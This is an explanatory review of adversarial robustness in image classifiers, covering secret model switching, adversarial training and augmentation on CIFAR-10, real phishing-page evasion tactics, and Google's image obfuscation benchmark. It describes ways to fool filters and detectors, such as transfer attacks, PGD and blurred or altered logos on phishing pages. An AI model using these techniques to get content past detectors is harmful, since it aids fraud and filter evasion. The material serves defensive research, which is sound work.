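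Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 points, from 36.41% to 36.07%. The operator could publish the 21.53% probability it uses to pick a model without doing worse. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a rock-paper-scissors player can safely announce that they will play each move a third of the time, but not that they are about to play rock. The same holds for any two-player zero-sum game. Only the operator's pick has to stay secret, and the attacker learns it in the public version of Fenaux and colleagues' game. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, with the random pick serving as the key, although an attacker can guess this key correctly 78% of the time.

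### How secrecy compares with hardening

Fenaux and colleagues solved the same game for each of the nine attacks on both datasets. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. It made no difference in the other seven, including VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10.

In the VNI-FGSM game on ImageNet, switching from an ordinary model to a hardened one lowers the error rate from 58.16% to 36.41% when the attacker knows which it is. This 21.75-point gain is about 64 times the gain from secrecy. On CIFAR-10, the same switch lowers the error rate from 85.55% to 29.47%. These gains only approximate the effect of hardening, because the ordinary and hardened groups also contain different architectures.

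A real attacker would also choose the best attack available. Fenaux and colleagues found that secrecy lowers the error rate from such an attacker by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Hardening helps more than it did against VNI-FGSM alone, because some other attacks do even better against ordinary models. It cuts the highest error rate caused by any of the nine attacks from 71.09% to 36.41% on ImageNet, and from 98.43% to 29.47% on CIFAR-10.

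Most of the small benefit of secrecy has little to do with resisting attacks. In the VNI-FGSM game, the ordinary model does better against a hardened surrogate only because it makes fewer mistakes on unaltered photos. The attack adds 10.62 points to its error rate but only 8.07 points to the hardened model's. If we count only the errors the attack adds, the hardened model does better against both surrogates, so the operator should always run it and gains nothing from secrecy. Recalculating all 11 cases this way removes the benefit of secrecy in seven and leaves at most 0.27 points in the other four. The mixed strategy is therefore mostly a way to recover some of the accuracy on unaltered photos that is lost through hardening, though total error is still reasonable for an operator to minimise, since both kinds of mistake do harm.

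Secrecy helps more if attackers guess wrong. If the operator always runs the hardened ImageNet model and the attacker assumes it is ordinary, the error rate is 30.01% instead of 36.41%, a gain of 6.40 points for the operator. The gain on CIFAR-10 is 13.79 points. Some attackers would probably make this mistake, since many published attacks use ordinary surrogates by default. But an attacker can avoid it by always using a hardened surrogate. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, this guarantees an error rate of at least 34.84%, which limits the operator's gain from secrecy to 1.57 points.

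### Keeping the choice secret

Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker gets one attempt per image and learns nothing from the target beforehand. An operator who follows the mixed strategy has to decide how often to choose a model at random, and choosing either rarely or often causes problems if the attacker can try more than once.

If the operator chooses between the models again for each submission, the attacker can resend the same image until it reaches the ordinary model. With q at 21.53%, ten submissions have a 91% chance of reaching it at least once, so the attacker should prepare the image on an ordinary surrogate. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe this weakness in general terms in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomised classifier gets an image right with probability p, it gets it right N times in a row with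 probability p^N, which shrinks with every attempt unless p is 1. They compared a defence that adds fresh random noise to each input with a version that reuses the same noise. The randomised version became less accurate as the attacker repeated each image, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same.

If the operator instead chooses once and keeps that model running, the attacker can test whether it is hardened. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models misclassified 86% of the images prepared with VNI-FGSM on ordinary surrogates, and hardened ones misclassified 16%, so about ten test images would usually be enough to tell them apart. On ImageNet the figures are 58% and 30%, so it might take a few dozen. Fenaux and colleagues set query attacks aside because operators can limit how many queries each user sends, but few limits are strict enough to block a few dozen queries. Oh and colleagues' method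 for inferring a network's training procedure from its outputs might also reveal whether it is hardened.

A leak does more harm than secrecy does good. If attackers always found out which ImageNet model was running, the mixed strategy would give an average error rate of

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09%

This is 4.68 points worse than always running the hardened model. The mixed strategy is therefore worth using only if the chance of a leak is below about 7%. Even without a leak, an operator may find it hard to justify running an unhardened model a fifth of the time to gain a third of a point.

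### Larger changes to the image

The game also depends on the small perturbation budgets. Awad and colleagues ran a transfer attack on ImageNet models with a budget of 16/255, four times as large. Ordinary targets misclassified 67.1% of the images prepared on ordinary surrogates and 73.4% of those prepared on hardened ones. Hardened targets misclassified 51.9% and 86.8%, respectively.

The hardened surrogate worked better against both kinds of target, so an attacker would gain nothing from knowing whether the target was hardened. With a hardened surrogate, the attacker even caused more errors in hardened models than in ordinary ones. However, Awad and colleagues hardened their models only against changes of up to 2/255, an eighth of what the attacker could use, and they tested only one attack. Stronger hardening or a different attack might give a different result.

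Wang and colleagues found something similar at 16/255. The simple gradient attack fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time when it was computed on a hardened surrogate, but only 6.2% when it was computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. They warn that changes this large can damage the picture's content, which causes errors even in models that do not share a weakness.

### Whether hiding more would help more

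Fenaux and colleagues argue that secrecy could do more than their game shows. In the game, the operator hides only whether the model has been hardened, and the only alternative to a hardened model is an unprotected one. They expect that an operator who secretly switched between several defences could gain much more, especially if attacks on one defence rarely worked on the others. They did not test this, and describe it as outside the scope of their study.

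Their results do show the most that such an operator could gain. Hardened ImageNet models misclassify 28.34% of photos with no attack and 36.41% under the VNI-FGSM attack. Even if hiding more about a hardened model made the attack fail completely, the error rate would fall by only 8.07 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it would fall by at most 17.19 points.

Other hidden facts can matter more than hardening does. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 unhardened detectors of manipulated faces, varying the architecture, pretraining and training data. They ran two transfer attacks with perturbations of at most 8/255 and compared surrogates that shared one of these features with the target to surrogates that did not.

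| Feature shared with the target | Rise in success, first attack | Rise in success, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Type of pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |

These figures, like the 6.40 points that an attacker on ImageNet loses by guessing wrong, greatly overstate the loss for an attacker who can try several surrogates. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate with the target's architecture or its full training data. For 64.48% of the images, at least one of the remaining surrogates produced a version that fooled the target. They call this an upper limit, because the attacker would have to submit 60 or 80 versions of each image or know in advance which one would work.

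Switching between defences also helps only if they are vulnerable to different attacks, and Wang and colleagues warn that many are not. They tested filters that try to remove tampering from an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Attacks prepared on one filter got past eight others 80.4% of the time on average, though the attacker also had the classifier behind the filters. By contrast, attacks on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time.

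Combining an ordinary and a hardened model does not solve the problem either. Djilani and colleagues tested one such combination, which ranked second on RobustBench for resistance to white-box attacks. Against seven attacks prepared on ordinary surrogates, it did worse than older models with basic adversarial training. They suspect the attacks exploited its ordinary component.

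## CIFAR-10 classifiers: random augmentation compared with adversarial training

Data augmentation alone gives CIFAR-10 classifiers almost no protection against attackers who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the usual limit, but it makes adversarial training considerably more effective. Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, while augmentation takes almost no extra computation and usually raises it. Researchers have compared the two mostly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos and 10,000 test photos. The attackers in these tests have the model's parameters, so the results don't measure the effect of secrecy.

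### Why random changes rarely do harm

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photo by a weight, adds the results and labels the photo "cat" if the total is above zero. Each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight and increases every value that has a negative one. All the small changes then push the score the same way, and together they lower it by

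3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker tosses a coin for each value instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. What remains typically grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The deliberate change moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, although both alter every value by the same amount. A cat photo that scores 0.5 would almost certainly still be classified as a cat after the random change, but the deliberate one would lower its score to −0.46. Trying more random changes would not help, because each has less than a 1 in 10¹⁶⁶ chance of moving the score even half as far as the worst change. The ratio grows with image size, rising from 55 to 388 for a photo of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values.

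Training on the worst change therefore affects this classifier's weights much more than training on noisy copies, which has little effect. The worst change moves every photo's score towards the wrong answer by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the weights. Only shrinking the weights can reduce this shift, so training pushes towards zero the weights that contribute little to telling the classes apart.

Flips and crops rarely resemble the small, coordinated change that an attacker would calculate, because the developer does not choose them to lower the score. They also change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Real networks are not linear, but this difference still applies to them.

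### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training searches for that coordinated change. It adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), the error on an image x of class y after the worst change δ that the budget ε allows. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the developer approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Training on each batch of images goes as follows:

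1. Add a random change to each image, within the budget ε.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's error.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, often 2/255, in the direction that raises the error.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to lower its error on the altered images, then move on to the next batch.

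Steps 3 and 4 amount to

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

where ∇L is the gradient and "clip" keeps each value between −ε and ε. In the linear example, the gradient always points the same way, so four steps of 2/255 from the original photo would reach the worst change exactly. In a neural network, the direction shifts as the image changes, which is why the attack recalculates it at every step.

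Many recent models use a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which trains the model to classify the unaltered image correctly and to give nearly the same answer for the altered one. The developer chooses how much weight to give the second goal. More weight can make the model more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images.

The repeated gradient calculations take most of the time in adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, estimate that training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure at nine times. A developer who plans to keep the parameters secret can instead train against attacks prepared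 on fixed public models.

Using fewer attack steps in training saves time but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the quick attack used in training but stays vulnerable to a more thorough one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it succeeded in all four runs and averaged 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The only better method in the comparison used several attack steps and needed several times as much computation.

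The standard test for these models is AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its rankings. It runs three attacks that use the model's gradients and one that uses only the model's outputs to chosen queries. If the query attack succeeds where the other three fail, the model may be disrupting the gradient calculation without being any harder to fool. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, because a fixed test can miss weaknesses.

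### Augmentation without adversarial training

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether augmentation alone makes a model harder to fool. They trained a common image network, ResNet-18, with five newer kinds of augmentation:

- MixUp blends two images and their labels.
- Manifold MixUp blends the network's internal representations of two images.
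- CutOut blanks out a square of the image.
- CutMix replaces part of one image with a piece of another.
- The fifth method replaces training photos with pictures of the same class from an image generator.

They applied each method to between 10% and 100% of the training images, in ten steps, and trained three networks at each setting. They also combined each method with classical edits, a random mix of crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. The table compares the results with those of a network trained without augmentation. The attacks used 100-step PGD.

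| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, used alone | Accuracy under attack, used alone | Accuracy under attack, with classical edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical edits | Much higher | Much higher | Not applicable |
| MixUp | Slightly lower | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Manifold MixUp | Much higher | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| CutMix | Much higher | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| CutOut | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Much higher |
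| Generated images | Much lower | Same or slightly higher | Slightly higher |

Four of the five newer methods, when used alone, made the network easier to fool. With MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix, this effect grew with the share of training images altered. CutMix and Manifold MixUp also raised clean accuracy, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the harm.

All five newer methods did better than no augmentation when combined with classical edits. The classical edits probably caused the improvement, since they did at least as well alone as in any of the combinations. Earlier studies had nearly always tested the newer methods together with classical edits, so their results could not separate the two effects.

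These differences also depend on the attack budget being very small. The main results are for changes of up to 1/255, a limit Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose because it was just large enough to separate the methods. They plot the results for larger budgets but don't list the values, so the figures here are approximate.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, from worst to best augmentation |
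|---|---|
| 1/255 | 5% to 40% |
| 2/255 | 0% to 12% |
| 4/255 | 0% to 2% |
| 8/255 | 0% to 0.25% |

At 8/255, the attack succeeds almost every time, so the choice of augmentation makes no practical difference. Training with augmentation therefore helps by at most about a quarter of a point against an attacker who has the parameters.

The same experiments show that real networks are much more vulnerable to deliberate changes than to random ones. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues added random changes at least as large overall as the attacker's, the CIFAR-10 networks changed their answers only about 0.3% to 1% of the time, whereas the attack made them wrong about 50% to 90% of the time. The networks that random changes affected most were also the easiest to attack, so sensitivity to noise can be a rough warning sign.

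It is less clear why mixing images does harm. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues suspect that training on mixed images makes the network learn fragile patterns. To test this, they compared augmented images with two sets of images, one built from the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use and the other from patterns that hardened networks use. About 53% of MixUp images and 54% of CutMix images had their nearest neighbour in the fragile set, compared with 13% of images with classical edits. But 30% of CutMix images had their nearest neighbour in the hardened set, compared with 9% of classically edited images. These differences may arise partly because mixed images have few close neighbours among themselves.

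Newer research has not found an augmentation that replaces adversarial training. *S²-FracMix* (2026) compares six ways of mixing images on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 79% to 83%, but a one-step gradient attack caused errors on 88% of images with CutMix and 73% with the best method. An attack with more steps would probably have caused more errors. *The Power of Many* (2025) also finds that single augmentation methods generally provide little resistance. It reports the best results so far for augmentation alone, from combining several methods with soft labels, which assign some probability to the wrong classes.

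*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about AugMix, which blends several edited versions of one image. AugMix helps with natural variation such as noise, which adversarial training does not guarantee, so some developers combine the two by training the model to give similar answers to the original image, an AugMix version and an attacked version. On X-rays, this improved clean accuracy and kept much but not all of the resistance to attack.

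### Augmentation within adversarial training

Adversarial training has its own weakness, *robust overfitting*, which augmentation can help with. The model learns to resist attacks on the photos it trained on without becoming equally resistant on new ones. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, partway through training. Accuracy under attack on test images jumps at that point and then falls as training continues, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows for a ResNet-18. Accuracy under attack on the training images keeps rising.

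Even a strong model can have a large gap between its accuracy on training photos and on test photos. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested one in *MeanSparse* that correctly classified 99% of its training photos and 93% of the test photos, a gap of about 6 points. Under attack, it correctly classified 93% and 74%, a gap of about 20 points.

Stopping the training at the peak avoids the later decline. More training data also helps. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 real photos from another collection. Three earlier studies had found that augmentation beyond simple cropping did not improve adversarial training, even though it seemed a natural substitute for more photos.

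Rebuffi and colleagues found that the newer augmentations did help when combined with *weight averaging*. This keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ′, and updates it after each training step:

θ′ ← 0.999 × θ′ + 0.001 × θ

The finished model uses θ′, which with these numbers is mostly an average over the last thousand or so steps, or about ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training photos. The table shows the accuracy of a network with 36 million parameters under attacks with a budget of 8/255.

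| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Padding and random cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

CutMix did slightly worse than cropping without averaging, which fits the earlier studies, but about 3 points better with averaging. Averaging works much like a vote among versions of the model from different points in training, and it helps most when those versions are about equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix met both conditions. Its accuracy under attack stayed level late in training, and on the 10,000 test photos, each of three versions made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made. With cropping alone, later versions got worse, so averaging over too many of them lowered the result.

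A larger network with 267 million parameters reached 60.07% accuracy under attack with CutMix, compared with 57.14% for the previous best model trained without extra photos. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 87.25%. AutoAttack's query attack succeeded on no images that the gradient attacks had missed, so the gain does not seem to come from disrupted gradients. Smaller networks benefited less. A ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points under attack but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy.

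The kind of edit matters too. MixUp gained only about one point over cropping, and inverting the colours lowered accuracy under attack by 5 to 7 points compared with a typical edit. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that useful edits preserve fine local detail, which CutMix does inside each patch and MixUp does not. The developer should also augment the image before attacking it, because pasting a patch over an attacked image destroys part of the attack.

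Generated images helped more than CutMix. In the companion paper, Rebuffi and colleagues produced a million images with a publicly available generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training photos. Adding them raised the large network's accuracy under attack to 63.58%, and using CutMix as well raised it to 64.20%, 7 points above the previous best. The quality of the generator made a big difference. In the smaller network, images from a diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing noise, added 6.3 points, while images from two other kinds of generator added only 1.6 and 1.1.

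One explanation is that the diffusion model's pictures are more varied than CutMix's. Rebuffi and colleagues found each new picture's nearest neighbour among the training photos, the test photos and the other new pictures. For CutMix, it was a training photo 84% of the time and a test photo 4% of the time. For the diffusion model, the figures were 22% and 20%, so its pictures covered the unseen test photos almost as well as the training photos.

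Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, also found that variety matters. They used an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have few examples. Every augmentation they tried improved adversarial training, even without weight averaging. When they limited one of these methods to a single type of edit, such as rotation or a change in contrast, only the change in contrast helped. They conclude that the benefit comes from mixing edits, probably because the mixture makes up for the missing examples.

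These results conflict less with Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' findings than they seem to. CutMix makes an ordinary network easier to fool because nothing in ordinary training discourages reliance on fragile patterns, and CutMix may even encourage the network to use more of them. It makes an adversarially trained network harder to fool because the attack steps already penalise those patterns, and augmentation helps the resistance carry over to new photos.

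The classical edits also proved valuable in both lines of research. In adversarial training without weight averaging, cropping alone raised Rebuffi and colleagues' result by 11 points, much more than CutMix later added. *TASER* (2026) reports a similar gain for TRADES with a ResNet-18, where flips and crops together raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.0% to 34.4%. The paper's own addition to the training gained 7.4 points without augmentation, but the gain did not carry over to training with the full set of flips and crops, which shows why new methods need testing with these edits in place.

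### The best models so far

The best accuracy under attack has risen by about 9 points since 2021, largely because of more generated data and more computing power. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench had tested at 8/255. The top model was still one from 2024, by Amini and colleagues.

| Model | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
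|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | None | 87.3% | 60.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | 500,000 real | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues | Same model, modified after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Bartoldson and colleagues used 6,000 times as many generated images as CIFAR-10 has training photos, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also used a larger network, so the extra data does not explain the whole improvement. Another of their models, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% accuracy under attack. Choosing the network's size more carefully could also save computing. A network with 79 million parameters scored 71.6%, beating an earlier one with 267 million that took as much computing to train.

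Amini and colleagues did not train a new model. They took the one from Bartoldson and colleagues and added a filter before each activation function, the step in a network layer that transforms its internal values. If an internal value a is close to its average μ over the training data, the filter replaces it with that average:

a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, otherwise a stays the same

The threshold T is larger for values that vary more. Small variations around the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. The filter raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05. It doesn't make an ordinary model resistant, so it can supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

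The filter also disrupts gradients, because small changes to a filtered value have no effect on the output, so some of the measured gain may come from a weaker attack. Amini and colleagues report that the filter helps against attacks that do not use gradients, and that an attack designed to account for it lowers accuracy only slightly. The unfiltered model's 73.7% is still the safer estimate of what training has achieved.

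An ordinary model gets almost every image wrong at this budget, so adversarial training improves accuracy by roughly 74 points against an attacker who has the parameters. This benefit applies only to small changes like these, not to visible edits such as overlays. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered photos. The leading model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which classifies 99.5% of them correctly. Across the 98 hardened models, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

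More data and computing may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of hundreds of training runs and predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance by scaling up current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their best model needed.

The 90% limit is partly due to the test itself, because a change of 8/255 can turn a small, blurry photo of a horse into something that people no longer recognise as a horse. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model had got wrong. They could not reliably identify the original class in 727 of them, and for some of these they chose the same wrong class as the model. Leaving out those 727 images raises the model's accuracy under attack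 from 73.7% to 79.5%. A panel of four is small, but the people's average accuracy was also about 90%, assuming they would have correctly classified every image that the model got right.

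## Google's image obfuscation benchmark: training on the edits that attackers use

The attackers in the CIFAR-10 tests could change each pixel value only slightly. Someone who wants to post a banned picture has more freedom, because the edit can be obvious as long as people still recognise what the picture shows. They can make such edits with ordinary image software, without knowing anything about the filter. In 2023, researchers at Google published a benchmark, or standard test, built from edits similar to the ones people use against the company's own filters. Models trained on 19 of these edits handled them well but improved much less on three edits that were not in their training.

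### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Criminals seem to rely mostly on simple edits. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident in which someone had calculated a change to fool a model. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from the neural-network phishing detector it was running.

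*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains how one commercial detector of this kind works. The detector compares each page with the websites of well-known brands and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. It treats pages with high scores as phishing and sends those with intermediate scores to a human analyst. A page with a low score probably belongs to an unrelated business. An exact copy of a bank's login page is therefore easy to catch, so an attacker does better with a page that a hurried customer would still mistake for the bank's but that the detector scores lower.

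In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied returned uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Two researchers examined 100 of the others and tried to identify how attackers had disguised them. The table shows the seven most common tactics, with counts as reproduced in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). Some pages used more than one tactic.

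| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Nobody can be sure that the attackers made these edits to fool the detector, or that the edits caused its mistakes. A forger might use a blurry logo out of carelessness. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove attackers never use gradients, and a small calculated change would be hard to spot in a screenshot.

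Attackers lose some victims when their edits are visible. Yuan and colleagues showed pages from this collection to people who knew that the study was about phishing. The participants spotted these pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, but still judged them genuine 35% of the time. People who are not expecting phishing would probably do worse.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), Ji, Lee and colleagues found similar tactics in a much larger collection. They ran detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. On one page, the attackers had changed Facebook's name to capital letters in another font. On others, they had removed the logo, which defeats any detector that uses the logo to identify the brand.

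Ji and colleagues then made visible edits and calculated white-box changes to logos from 110 popular websites. Either kind could seriously weaken detectors that rely on logos. Detectors that compare whole screenshots still flagged the pages, but had trouble telling which brand they imitated. The researchers recommend, among other things, that detectors also read the text on the page, so that they depend less on the logo's appearance.

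### What secrecy can do against blind edits

A *blind edit* is an edit that the attacker chooses without any information about the model, so it works equally well whether the parameters are secret or public. Suppose a filter classifies 40% of images correctly under the best blind edit and 5% under a white-box attack. Hiding the parameters can then raise accuracy under attack by at most 35 points, to 40%, because an attacker who knows nothing about the model can still use the blind edit. To get above 40%, the owner has to change the model or its training.

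The same blind edit often works on many models because it removes or covers information they all need, so the attacker does not have to find a good surrogate. Adding newswire words, which got spam past both of Lowd and Meek's filters, was close to a blind edit too.

As with spam filters, hiding the responses probably helps more than hiding the parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including query attacks, and only a few cases reach the neural networks in the last layer. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so an attacker may not know which layer caught a message, or even that machine learning was involved.

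Skilled attackers who can see a model's responses can evade it without using gradients. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past hidden detectors using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of the leading teams, the winners were the last to submit their solutions and the third-placed team was the first. Counting only queries can therefore understate the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the attackers' time.

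Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. This is a better argument for secrecy than most researchers offer, and it conflicts with Carlini and colleagues' advice to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a related argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see such a system's gradients or query it, so the paper considers blind edits, made without either kind of access, the most practical attack. It also argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks give too little protection to justify the resources they need. But if blind edits are the main threat, hiding the model's parameters does little to stop them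 either.

### The 22 edits and how the benchmark scores them

Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, made 22 edits that resemble those they had seen people use against Google's image filters. They applied each one to ImageNet photos. Developers may train on 19 of the edits, which include covering a photo with icons or text, shifting rows of pixels sideways, and repainting the photo in the style of a famous painting. The other three are for testing only:

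- *ColorPatternOverlay* turns the photo grey and covers it with a coloured, slightly transparent pattern.
- *LowContrastTriangles* uses triangles to divide the photo into three areas, then reduces the contrast by a different amount in each.
- *PerspectiveComposition* tilts the photo and places it inside another picture, for example on a phone screen or in a window.

To set the strength of each edit, the researchers searched for the settings that caused the most errors in one large network, then weakened the edit until people could recognise at least 48 of 50 sample images. They then applied the edits without looking at any model's answers, choosing the settings at random for each photo. The benchmark therefore imitates an attacker who has tested some editing tools on one model and then uses them on others.

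Strong edits make it hard even for people to tell similar breeds of dog apart, so the benchmark uses 16 broad classes, such as dogs, birds and boats. Each class counts equally towards the score, because otherwise a model that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%.

The main score counts a photo only if the model classifies it correctly under all three held-out edits. If cₖ(x) is 1 when the model gets photo x right under edit k, and 0 when it gets it wrong, then

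worst-case score = average of c₁(x) × c₂(x) × c₃(x)

This can be much lower than the accuracy on any one edit. A model that is right 80% of the time under each of the three edits scores 80% if it fails on the same photos each time, 40% if it never fails on the same photo twice, and about 51% if its mistakes under the different edits are unrelated.

The score applies to an attacker who can post three versions of a picture and needs only one to get through. An attacker who posts just one version, using one of the edits at random, would succeed less often. The three held-out edits are also unusually hard. Of the 1,540 ways to choose three edits from 22, this choice gave one of the lowest scores for nearly every type of model.

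Stimberg and colleagues tested 38 existing models that had not trained on the edits. The best, scoring about 62%, was a large vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The best version of CLIP, the public network that links pictures with captions, scored 55.5% but beat the vision transformer on PerspectiveComposition. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training data contained similar pictures.

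Using CLIP for that edit and the vision transformer for the other two would raise the score to 69.8%. Counting a photo as correct whenever either model gets it right would raise it to 80.4%. A real filter cannot do this, because it would need the correct label to choose between the models' answers, but the higher score shows that most edited photos still contain enough information for a model to recognise them.

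### Augmentation that resembles the edits

The researchers then tested whether ordinary data augmentation prepares a model for edits that were not in its training data. They trained a ResNet-50 on unedited photos with each of seven kinds of augmentation.

| Augmentation | What it does to the training photos | Better on all three held-out edits? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | Varies the colours | No |
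| AugMix | Blends several edited versions of one photo | No |
| AutoAugment | Applies combinations of edits chosen by an automatic search | No |
| RandAugment | Applies edits chosen at random | No |
| Random erasing | Covers a random rectangle | No |
| CutMix | Replaces part of a photo with a piece of another | Yes |
| MixUp | Blends two photos and their labels | Yes |

All seven raised the worst-case score, MixUp by far the most. MixUp also clearly improved accuracy on 15 of the 19 edits meant for training, though the network had not seen any of those either.

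An augmentation tended to help most against edits that resembled it. MixUp, which blends two photos, did best when the edit covered the photo with icons, text or another picture. CutMix did best on edits such as placing a smaller copy of the photo on top of an unrelated one. AugMix handles natural noise well, and it helped a lot with LowContrastTriangles but not with PerspectiveComposition, which is very unlike that noise.

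This is consistent with Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' finding that MixUp and CutMix, used alone, make networks easier to fool with tiny calculated changes. Mixing images trains a network to recognise objects that are faded or partly hidden, which helps against overlays but not against those changes. An owner who tests augmentations against only one of these attacks could easily choose one that makes the model more vulnerable to the other.

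### Training on known edits and meeting new ones

Training on the edits worked very well against those same edits. Half of the training photos were unedited, and the rest were divided equally among the edits. ResNets of three sizes reached high accuracy on the 19 training edits. A vision transformer did better, with accuracy above 90% on every edit and above 95% on most. Unlike adversarial training, training on the edits did not reduce accuracy on unedited photos, and that accuracy rose slightly in the tests with a growing number of edits.

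The ResNets improved much less on the three held-out edits, even at the largest size. The vision transformer improved noticeably on ColorPatternOverlay and LowContrastTriangles, but not on PerspectiveComposition. This problem had been more extreme with PDFrate, where retraining on one disguise left it vulnerable to another.

To test whether training on one edit helps with others, Stimberg and colleagues trained each network on unedited photos and a single type of edit. Five of the edits, including text overlays and shifted lines, greatly improved accuracy on ColorPatternOverlay. Accuracy on PerspectiveComposition improved only slightly, even with the two training edits that most resemble it. One of those tilts the photo, and the other shrinks it and places it on another picture. PerspectiveComposition does both, and training on either edit alone did not prepare a network well for the combination.

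Training on one kind of edit sometimes helped with another kind much more than the other way around. Training on photos placed over unrelated pictures raised accuracy on photos placed over a blurred copy of themselves by more than 30 points, but the reverse raised accuracy by less than 10 points. Unrelated backgrounds are probably harder to handle because they contain no clue to the right answer, whereas a blurred dog still looks somewhat like a dog.

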